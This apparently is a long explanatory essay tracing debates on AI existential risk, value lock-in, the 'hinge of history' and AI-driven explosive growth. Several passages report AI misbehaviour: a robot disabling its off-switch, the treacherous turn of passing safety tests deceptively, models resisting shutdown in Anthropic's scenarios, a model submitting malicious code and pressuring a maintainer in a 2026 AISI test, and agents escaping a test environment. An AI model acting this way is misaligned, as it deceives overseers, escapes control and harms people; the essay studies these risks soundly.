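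Bostrom had already granted in 2012 that a machine might place no value on its own survival, but he argued that survival could still be useful to it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same reply to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores one point if the coffee arrives and nothing otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that simply maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

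LeCun replied that only incompetent engineers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He is right about the coffee example, since a penalty of 0.06 points for touching the switch would reverse the robot's choice. A drive to survive can therefore result from simple scoring, which engineers can change. It is still disputed whether they could anticipate every harmful shortcut available to a machine more intelligent than they are.

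Neither side's example captures how today's AI systems acquire their aims. Engineers reward some behaviour, discourage other behaviour, and find out afterwards what the system has learned, rather than writing its aims line by line as the coffee robot's designer would. A language model has no evolutionary past, but it learns from the writing of people who do, and that writing is full of characters who cling to life and scheme for power. LeCun's objection defeats the claim that any intelligent machine must want to dominate, but it doesn't show that a machine trained in this way won't learn a similar desire.

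### Whether people could correct a mistake

Engineers make mistakes with every new technology and usually learn from the accidents. Bostrom had argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. This applies to a large asteroid as much as to AI, but an AI can also look safer when somebody is watching it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the treacherous turn. For years, machines get safer as they get smarter. Driverless cars crash less, and military robots hit fewer bystanders. A laboratory then tests a much more general system in isolation, finds that it behaves better and better, and releases it. The system had been cooperating because it was weak, and it stops once it is strong. It need not have planned this from the beginning. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, for example, would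 behave well because that pleased the sponsor, until it discovered that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully.

If this is right, passing a safety test is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a safe system always passes the test, and a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system has dangerous aims. If half of all dangerous systems would also pass, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 11%. If 95% would pass, because they can recognise a test, a pass lowers it only to 19%.

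The same feature makes the theory hard to test. If a safe machine and a patient, treacherous one would both behave well, no amount of good behaviour can show which one the laboratory has built. The theory does become testable if ability grows gradually, because weaker machines ought to make clumsy attempts at deception that people notice before one succeeds. A sudden jump in ability would remove that warning. Yudkowsky's chapter compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists stacked graphite and uranium layer by layer, and the reaction could sustain itself only from about the 57th layer.

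Developers have since tested many systems of intermediate ability, and some clumsy attempts have come to light. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported that models in invented workplace scenarios sometimes broke the law or disobeyed direct commands to avoid shutdown or replacement, and that in some cases a fictional person died as a result. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, so the results show what models can do under pressure but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

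*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful.

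*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The model was tested with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking, so the test is a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter.

The incident is most relevant to the orthogonality thesis, because the model could recognise the harm and attacked anyway. Knowing what people value did not guarantee that it would act on those values. The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence, since deceit was useful for the task. But a model can use deceitful or harmful means to finish a task without having any lasting ambition, so the case is weak evidence that this one wanted power or survival for itself. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested,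 which makes the improvement less reassuring and ambiguous in the way Bostrom described in 2014.

The 2026 record on correcting mistakes is mixed. The institute could rerun the scenario and compare models, so trial and error worked as it should. But between May and July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised this only afterwards. People can still recover from mistakes of this size. No test so far can establish whether they could recover from one made by a far more capable system.

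### AI and the other threats

AI could also make other dangers larger or smaller. A warming climate can make them larger by causing famines or straining relations between nuclear powers. But AI, unlike a warming climate or an asteroid, could also reduce them, for example by helping to design a vaccine.

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early because he thought it could advise on policy and speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He concluded that if humanity had to face both, it should face superintelligence first so that it could help with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky agreed, provided the AI was safe.

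Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and some other technology carries a 5% risk, which a successful AI would cut to 1%. If AI comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89%. If AI comes second, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Survival is more likely with AI first at any level of AI risk below 100%, because that risk lowers both chances by the same proportion.

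The result depends on AI being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years allowed researchers to halve the risk to 5%, developing AI second would give a 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, chance of survival, slightly better than developing it first. So whether to hurry depends on how much safer a delay would make AI, even if AI could help against every other threat. In 2002 hardly anyone was working on making it safer.

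### Separate routes to disaster

The arguments about strange goals, self-preservation and treacherous turns all concern misalignment, but AI can be dangerous without it. In malicious use, the AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to kill people, for example with an engineered virus. LeCun's point about machines and dominance does not rule out this risk, because the human already has the motive.

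Another risk is concentration of power. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom considered a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to rule the world. The AI might work as its owners intended and still leave the world under a permanent dictatorship, an example of what later writers call value lock-in.

A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. An AI that always obeyed its owner would solve much of the misalignment problem but would also be ideal for a dictator. Giving everyone a copy would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would also equip anyone who wanted to start a plague. The 2008 survey's question about superintelligent AI covered only the total number of people killed. A participant who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have counted those deaths under AI, under engineered pandemics, or under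 both.

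## 2019 to 2023: whether this is the most influential time in history

Parfit and Sagan asserted that humanity is living through a decisive period, but neither argued for it at length. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (September 2019), William MacAskill asked his fellow longtermists whether the claim was true. He had the impression that many of them would give it a probability above 30%. His own probability was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said this range felt "very made-up and very unstable". He reworked the argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which appeared as a book chapter in 2022.

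He had a practical reason for asking. A longtermist with money can spend it now, or invest it and leave it to people who share the same aims. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Spending now is hard to justify unless the present offers opportunities that people in the future won't have.

MacAskill therefore defined the influence of a time as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it. The hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive now are, in this sense, among the most influential who will ever live. The definition has some odd results. It counts someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have kept him out of politics, as highly influential even if they did nothing, but not a hunter-gatherer who had no way of knowing that their choices could shape all later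 history.

### Perils and lock-in

The time of perils view is that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. MacAskill pointed out that high risk alone wouldn't make the present unusually influential. If the risk stays high permanently, humanity probably has a short future, so there is less to protect. If it keeps rising, money may be more useful to later people. If nobody can reduce it, spending money on it achieves nothing.

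The other view is about value lock-in, when one set of aims or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. If the technology for this is about to arrive, whoever controls it could decide how the rest of history goes. MacAskill associated this view with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were thinking of a superintelligence.

Past attempts to establish a permanent order have generally failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) attribute such failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and internal rebellion. They argue that AI could remove all four causes, even if it were only about as capable as a person.

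An institution would first have to preserve its aims. A written constitution doesn't cover situations its drafters never considered, but an AI could learn in detail what they wanted and apply it to new cases. Stored data decays, but comparing copies can correct the errors. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the data from local disasters.

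The institution would then have to keep pursuing those aims. AI systems could replace the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise rebel. A system that goes on learning might drift from its original aims, so the institution could periodically restart an untouched copy and have it judge the newer systems' behavior. If the institution also began with overwhelming military and economic power, it could watch for rivals and stop them early. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an arrangement could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless aliens interfered.

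They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. It also requires giving AI reliable aims, which developers can't yet do, and the three are less certain about the step on drift than about the rest. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so death may have limited tyranny less than people assume.

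Competition between societies might also prevent lock-in. Karnofsky (2021) accepted that it could in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, complained that MacAskill had confused an immortal power imposing its values on everybody with competition slowly selecting whichever values spread best, with nobody in charge. Who held power at the start would matter much more in the first case than in the second.

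### The argument from base rates

MacAskill argued that if *n* people will ever live, then before looking at any evidence, each should put their chance of being among the *m* most influential at *m*/*n*. Similarly, a resident of Scotland who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. The underlying principle is the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live.

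If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, with a billion people per century around each, then over a billion years there would be a trillion trillion people. The chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion people were still to come, the chance would be one in 100 million.

Strong evidence can make an improbable claim much more probable. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. MacAskill noted that a clinical trial just reaching the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for the time of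 perils or for lock-in consists of informal arguments about the future, and he couldn't see how they could provide a factor of ten million.

He also found the hypothesis "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, yet people rightly believe what they see when the cards are dealt. But if the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled. MacAskill thought that people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect their own reasoning. Others have believed something similar about their own times. More than 2,200 years ago Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in China, urged him to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

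### Why being early might change the odds

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the argument was wrong from the start to treat all times alike. Extinction can happen only once, and a permanent lock-in rules out any later one. If such an event has the same chance of happening in each period until it happens, it is more likely to happen in an early period than in any particular later one.

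Ord used the mathematician Laplace's rule that if something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). After humanity's first 2,000 centuries, the rule gives this century a one in 2,002 chance of being the most influential. But Ord thought it better to count lives than years. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 5%. Another standard starting assumption halves it to 2.5%. Ordinary evidence can change such estimates. For example, a Bayes factor of 3 raises 5% to 14%.

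MacAskill objected that the answer depends on whether counting starts from the first mammals, the first humans or the first computers. He added that, by the same rule, the first person should have thought they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength when the total population was known, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He thought MacAskill's approach proved too much, since it implied, before anyone had looked at the evidence, that extinction or lock-in within the next century was almost impossible.

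MacAskill noticed that he and Ord were partly answering different questions. Ord was estimating the chance that something decisive happens this century, and MacAskill the chance that people now can do more good than anyone else. A disaster that nobody could prevent would count toward Ord's estimate but not MacAskill's. Ord still seems to have the better case on the starting odds. MacAskill was sympathetic to giving earlier people more weight, and objected mainly to how much Ord gave them. If the weights fall over time at all, one in a million trillion is no longer the obvious starting point.

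Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in 2020, arguing that if a trillion trillion people are still to come, the main surprise is being among the first 100 billion or so, which has odds of about one in ten trillion. Anyone who expects that future has already accepted this coincidence. If a tenth of those early people are alive now, and the decisive century falls somewhere in the early period, then living in that century is only ten times as unlikely as being early.

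Shlegeris concluded that the coincidence should make people doubt that the future is long, or suspect that they are living in a simulation, but that it gave them little reason to doubt that early times are influential. He found the influence of early times quite plausible, because people confined to one planet may not survive their own technology, whereas no single disaster could reach every colony in a civilisation spread across distant galaxies.

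MacAskill accepted part of this. He thought that humanity's living on a single planet and growing unusually fast were strong reasons to expect the most influential people to live within the next few thousand years. But these facts don't favour the present century over others in that period. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within a given 10,000-year period, and nothing favours one century in it over another, each has a 0.1% chance. A large probability for this century requires a specific reason to expect the decisive event soon, and AI is the main candidate.

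In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objected to MacAskill's wording of the claim, which is that people now are among the most influential out of "a truly astronomical number of people who will ever live". Anyone who knew this was true would know that humanity was going to survive, and could stop worrying about extinction. Parfit had meant nearly the opposite, that survival was in doubt.

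Mogensen suggested that the *expected* number of future people should be astronomical, which leaves room for an early end. That possibility greatly raises the starting probability that a person alive at the time is among the million most influential people alive then or later. If the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, one in every 7,700 of them is in that group. A 10% chance of this makes the overall probability at least one in 77,000, however many people there might be if humanity survives. If *N* is the number of people in millions, the right starting probability is the average of 1/*N*, and dividing 1 by the average of *N* can give a figure that is far too low.

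One in 77,000 is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. The difference comes entirely from allowing for an early end, and much of the dispute was about how likely that was.

### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on starting odds, is that influence has grown along with scientific and moral knowledge, so if knowledge keeps growing, people in the future should be more influential than people today. He asked what a well-educated European in 1600 should have done with money meant for the long-run future. Such a person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and knew nothing of most of the dangers that could end humanity. They would have done better to pass the money on to later generations. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970, since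 scientists described nuclear winter only in the 1980s.

He calculated that if a donor has a 60% chance of making the right decision and a later person would have an 80% chance, passing the money to that person is worth a fifth of what the right decision would achieve.

That assumes the later person will still have the decision to make. Better knowledge in 2300 would be useless if extinction or lock-in had settled the important choices by 2100. Waiting is better only if the decision is more than 75% likely to stay open, because 0.75 × 80% is 60%. The inductive argument therefore depends on nothing irreversible being about to happen, and the history of knowledge is not evidence for that.

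Mogensen also found a problem with the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counted time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seemed to count spreading lasting religious values as spending, and it is hard to see why they should differ. More seriously, a donor choosing between spending and saving needs to know which would do more good if chosen today. If the value of both had risen together over the centuries and stayed equal, the rising value of spending would be no reason to save.

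Shlegeris accepted that influence had probably been rising, and thought the year somebody builds the first superintelligence would matter more than 2020 did. But he doubted that the rise could continue for long, because a civilisation whose extinction risk keeps growing doesn't last. He favoured building up people and skills for particular events a few decades away, which means a much shorter wait than leaving money to the distant future.

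### What one safer century is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) used a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that a higher risk of extinction often does not make preventing it more valuable. The final version of the paper is *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that the risk of extinction in each century is always *r*. Let *V* be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − *r*, people get through the present century. They then have *v*, and face a future just like the one they faced before, which is worth *V* again. So

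V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

If *r* is 1/6, Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years, the entire future is worth only five centuries, compared with 999 centuries if *r* is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, and survival is worth *v* + *V* = *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

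With *r* = 1/6, a 10% cut lowers the risk from 16.7% to 15%. Survival is worth 6*v*, so this reduction of 1.67 percentage points adds 0.1*v*. If the risk were 2%, the same 10% cut would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50*v*, so the gain would still be 0.1*v*. Higher risk makes the cut larger but lowers the value of survival by the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk would add just *v*.

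Reducing the risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking off one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.06*v* when it is one in six. The title of a 2023 announcement from Thorstad's employer, Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, is therefore slightly inaccurate. In the model, optimism can raise the value of reducing the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk itself.

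A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous amount of good, and Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be well worth the money. He disputes the stronger claim that reducing it is far more valuable than everything else. He also tried more generous assumptions, in which each century is worth more than the last. At a risk of one in six, the 10% cut is worth 0.6*v* if a century's value grows in proportion to its number in the sequence, and 6.6*v* if it grows with the square of that number.

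Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century then leads to a future worth about 10,000*v*, so the same cut of 1.67 percentage points is worth about 167*v*. That is more than 1,600 times as much as before, only because the risk is lower in later centuries.

If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the later risk is *s*, the gain is

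fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The table applies this formula to a 10% cut in this century's risk, with *r* at one in six.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.7v | 17v | 167v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8v | 80v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 3v | 32v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.6v | 5v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

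The period of danger has to be short, and humanity has to be almost completely safe afterwards. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to survive it, whatever anyone does in the first century.

### Whether AI could end the danger

Thorstad doubted that the risk would fall so far. Pessimists blame the risk on technology, which will presumably become more powerful, so on their premise one might expect the danger to grow. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad found few details of how this would happen. He accepted that uniting the world's nations might make governments care up to 20 times as much about survival, since a large country now counts only its own share of the world's people. But the risk would have to fall about 1,700-fold to go from one in six to 0.01%.

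The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. Thorstad considered this one of the best arguments, but replied that the most serious risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. Colonies on Mars would help humanity survive an asteroid strike, but probably not a hostile superintelligence.

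He set aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, because it raised too many other questions for one paper. Yet many of the people who most fear AI also hope it will do this. The kind of institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction for millions of years. Part of the danger from AI might also be limited to the transition to systems far more capable than people, because once those systems had been built and had proved trustworthy, nobody would have to make that transition again.

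The hope isn't absurd, but it would be hard to fulfil. A risk of 0.01% a century is about one in a million each year, and the institution would have to keep it that low while people or machines kept inventing things. It would also need so much power that any flaw in its aims could become permanent. Thorstad's model counts only extinction, so a safe and miserable dictatorship scores as well as a safe and happy democracy. If AI brought safety under a regime that made each later century worth a tenth as much, the gain in the one-century case would fall from 167*v* to about 17*v*, and the regime might itself be an existential catastrophe.

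A fall in risk can matter, however, even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the best case in the table and otherwise expects the risk to stay at one in six forever. The average gain is then about 1.8*v*, or 18 times the gain under constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't.

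This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, but his central finding still stands. Almost all of the 1.8*v* comes from the 1%. A longtermist who relies on it needs a reason to choose 1% over one in a million, and a high estimate of today's risk doesn't provide one.

### MacAskill's later view

By 2022 MacAskill sounded less sceptical. Hanson quoted the line "we can be pivotal" from *What We Owe the Future* and took MacAskill to be claiming that the next century or so is the most important in history. But in a chapter published that year, MacAskill still called the hinge of history hypothesis quite unlikely.

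He moved further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He now thought it fairly likely that events within the lifetimes of people alive today would have effects lasting as long as civilisation does. AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, rulers might stop dying, and governments or companies might choose the values of the new minds they created. He expected the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

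The figure of a third is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the 2019 post. If one century settles a third of what is uncertain, at most two others can settle as much, out of the millions there might be. The figure doesn't strictly contradict the post, because MacAskill defined influence by what a person can achieve with a given sum of money, and a great deal can be settled in a century without any one donor having much say in it.

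The essay also weakens his case for patience. He described how a government that could secure its power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, until nobody could remove it. He called this "lock-in escape velocity" and thought a government could probably already reach it. The point of no return could then pass long before anyone had the technology for permanent control, and money saved for wiser people in later centuries might come too late to do much.

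## 2020 to 2023: models in which AI makes the economy grow explosively

MacAskill had wanted a specific reason to expect something decisive this century. At Open Philanthropy, which funded work on AI safety, David Roodman and Tom Davidson looked for one in economics. They also wanted to test an estimate by their colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. By her definition, such AI would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, so her estimate had to be far too high if economists had good grounds for expecting 3% a year until 2100.

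### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied how growth had varied with the size of the economy since 10,000 BCE. His figures for world output start at $1.6 billion a year, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, and reach $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 prices. At the core of his model is the equation

g = s × y^B

where g is the yearly growth rate, y is output, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is anything above 0, growth is hyperbolic, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer had found a B of about 1 for population. Roodman's estimate for output, which he gave in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, was about 0.55. At that value the growth rate goes up by 46% each time output doubles.

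A smooth curve cannot represent events like the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so Roodman added random shocks, with mathematics that economists use to price stock options. Shocks in his model have lasting effects, because an economy that has good luck early is bigger afterwards and therefore grows faster. He plotted 20 imaginary histories, all beginning in 10,000 BCE. One took off by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. The actual historical figures stayed near the middle of the range.

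Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain. But when he started the model from the output of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output would never become infinite was one in 10^69. That probability is conditional on the equation being right, so it is not evidence that the equation is right.

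He tested the equation separately by fitting the model to the figures up to a given date, simulating what might come next, and checking where the real figure fell. If the equation were correct, the real figures should be spread evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than 90% of the simulations each time, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. The model therefore underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it in the past few decades.

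The second error has since grown. Without the random shocks, the equation implies a growth rate of 1 divided by the product of 0.55 and the number of years left. That rate was 6.5% in 2019, with 28 years left, and is 9% at the end of 2026, with 20 years left. The world economy has kept growing at about 3%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, built a version that started from the actual growth of recent years, which delayed the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years.

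Roodman thought that a formula no longer applies once it predicts infinite output, and that some factor it leaves out must then become important. For example, new inventions take time to spread, so output might become enormous but not infinite. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth use them up, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concluded that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a spike.

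This is a sensible way to read an impossible result, but it loses most of what made the result striking, because "unstable" implies neither a date nor a direction. The simulated collapse also depends on the assumption that people use up resources at the same rate however scarce they become, which Roodman thought unrealistic.

### Why people hold the loop back

Davidson accepted Kremer's explanation for the missing acceleration, that people stopped turning extra income into extra children. A weaker loop remains:

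1. Output pays for research.
2. Research raises productivity, which is how much a given number of workers and machines can produce.
3. Higher productivity raises output, which pays for more research.

Whether this runs away depends on how quickly the gains shrink from one round to the next. In the kind of model that Davidson found most convincing, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, productivity A grows at the rate

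g_A = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

where R is the number of researchers and δ, λ and φ are constants. Because φ is below 1, a higher A makes the growth rate lower. The more people already know, the more researchers it takes to add another 1%. Productivity can grow steadily only if R^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ), so in the long run

g_A = λ/(1−φ) × the growth rate of R.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how fast ideas were getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use that work in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* to put λ/(1−φ) at about 0.32 for the United States. At that value, if the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, productivity rises by 1.3% a year. Businesses also install more machines as they get richer, which brings growth in output per head to about 1.8%, close to the 2% that the richest countries have averaged since 1900. If the number of researchers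 stops rising, growth fades towards zero.

So steady economic growth has needed a steadily rising number of researchers, and extra output doesn't produce extra people. The share of people who do research can rise for a while, but not past 100%. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so Davidson's default forecast, without advanced AI, was that economic growth would slow too.

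Machines can't make up for a shortage of people for long. In a shorter account for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson imagines handing out laptops a billion at a time. The first billion make many people more productive, but once there are ten billion, another billion make hardly any difference because there is nobody to use them.

### What changes if AI can do the work

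An AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because money can buy more of it. By Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, growth accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when everything that money can buy rises by 1%, and the second is the 0.32 for research.

Today money can buy more machines and buildings but not a larger population. A 1% increase in machines and buildings alone raises output by about 0.3%, so the total is 0.62, and the loop fades unless the population keeps growing. If AI could replace every worker, a 1% increase in machines and AI workers together should raise output by 1%, because the economy could duplicate its factories and offices, and the total would be 1.32.

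In that economy, doubling the machines and AI workers would double output even with the old technology. The extra research would also raise productivity by roughly 25%, so output would grow to about two and a half times its previous level. There would be more to invest for each existing machine, so the next doubling would take less time. Ideas would still get harder to find, but the number of researchers would grow fast enough to more than make up for this.

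The condition determines whether growth tends to accelerate, but not how quickly. An economy could meet it and still take decades to reach growth of 30% a year, or run short of something else before then.

Davidson also questioned whether steady growth is as natural as it looks. In many models, growth is steady only if some constant has one exact value. For example, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady growth for ever if φ were exactly 1, but growth would eventually explode if φ were 1.01 and die away if it were 0.99. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, remarked of one such model that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such a lucky value. Davidson inferred that the steady growth since 1900 may be temporary. That weakens the case for expecting steady growth to continue, but it supports a slowdown as much as an explosion.

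His main conclusion was that explosive growth has a more than 10% chance of happening by 2100. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that capable enough AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that such AI causes explosive growth. The 10% was a minimum, and an appendix gives his own estimate as about 30%. He also put the chance that the world economy will take about 50 years to double by 2100 at 25% or more.

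Five years later, 30% looks low for the arrival of such AI, given that AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth is much harder to update, because no economy has yet had AI that can replace most of its workers, including manual workers.

### Karnofsky's limit

Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, took the argument to a wider audience in 2021 in his "most important century" series. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms and is too large for anyone to leave in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's.

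In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky discusses some readers' objection that growth doesn't have to use more material. A song can get better without using more atoms, for example, but songs would have to become astonishingly good for growth to continue this way. Energy would limit growth sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

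Karnofsky described three ways in which present growth could end:

- **Stagnation.** Ideas and resources run out, and growth fades.
- **Explosion.** Some technology that can stand in for human minds, such as advanced AI, makes the economy double every year or even every month, until it reaches its physical limits. At one doubling a year it would run out of atoms in about 250 years, and at one a month in about 20.
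- **Collapse.** A catastrophe ends humanity or sets civilisation back so far that it never grows this fast again. He mentions climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI as possible causes.

Karnofsky thought science, like economic output, had advanced unusually fast. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which begins four million years ago, 553 of the 654 pages cover the time since 1500. He conceded that reference books may give too much space to the recent past.

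The atom argument is weak evidence that the end is near, since growth could continue at 2% for another thousand years and then slow gently. Karnofsky concluded from the limit that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. That makes the present unusual if humanity has a long future, but it is no reason to expect the break in this century rather than in one of the next 80. For that he relied on the prospect of AI and on Roodman's curve, which has serious problems.

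### Doubts about the ancient figures

Garfinkel looked for evidence that growth had accelerated before modern times and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before. He agreed that growth had sped up around the industrial revolution, but thought that a single jump explained this at least as well as acceleration over thousands of years.

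The curve is sensitive to errors in estimates of ancient population. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, and 425 million in 1500, which imply that growth rose from about 0.04% a year in the first period to 0.06% in the second. If the population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead fell from about 0.04% to 0.03%. Nobody knows the ancient population well enough to rule this out.

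The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that bad data should leave people uncertain rather than convinced that growth came in jumps. He also said that a model with separate phases is easier to fit to any record, and that growth clearly kept speeding up for centuries after 1500, when the records are better. Roodman admitted in his own comment that growth may have come in bursts, and that the data were so poor that sophisticated mathematics might be no more useful than ordinary argument. But he pointed out that Hanson, who favoured separate phases, also thought another enormous jump was possible.

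Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, still considered the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration. "Ambiguous" seems right, and Garfinkel's criticism seriously weakens any forecast that extends the curve, including the date of 2047. It weakens Davidson's argument about AI less, because the figures that produced the total of 1.32 describe the modern American economy and don't depend on estimates of ancient population.

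### Signs of slowing down

The economist Robert Gordon doubted that change is unusually fast even now. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he held that daily life in the United States changed faster between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870 few American homes had running water, none had electric light, and nobody owned a car. By 1970 nearly every home had running water and electric light, and most families had a car. Changes since then have been greatest in communication, entertainment and computing. Roodman noticed a similar slowdown in flight. People first walked on the moon, and the Boeing 747 entered service, about 50 years before he wrote, and aircraft had advanced far more in the half-century before that than in the half-century after.

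Gordon's comparison is a good answer to the view that rising output proves life is changing faster than ever. A 2% increase in a rich economy is worth far more in dollars than a 2% increase in a poor one, but the people living through it may not feel a bigger change. The comparison is weaker as a prediction about AI, because half a century of slow change doesn't show what would happen if machines could invent things.

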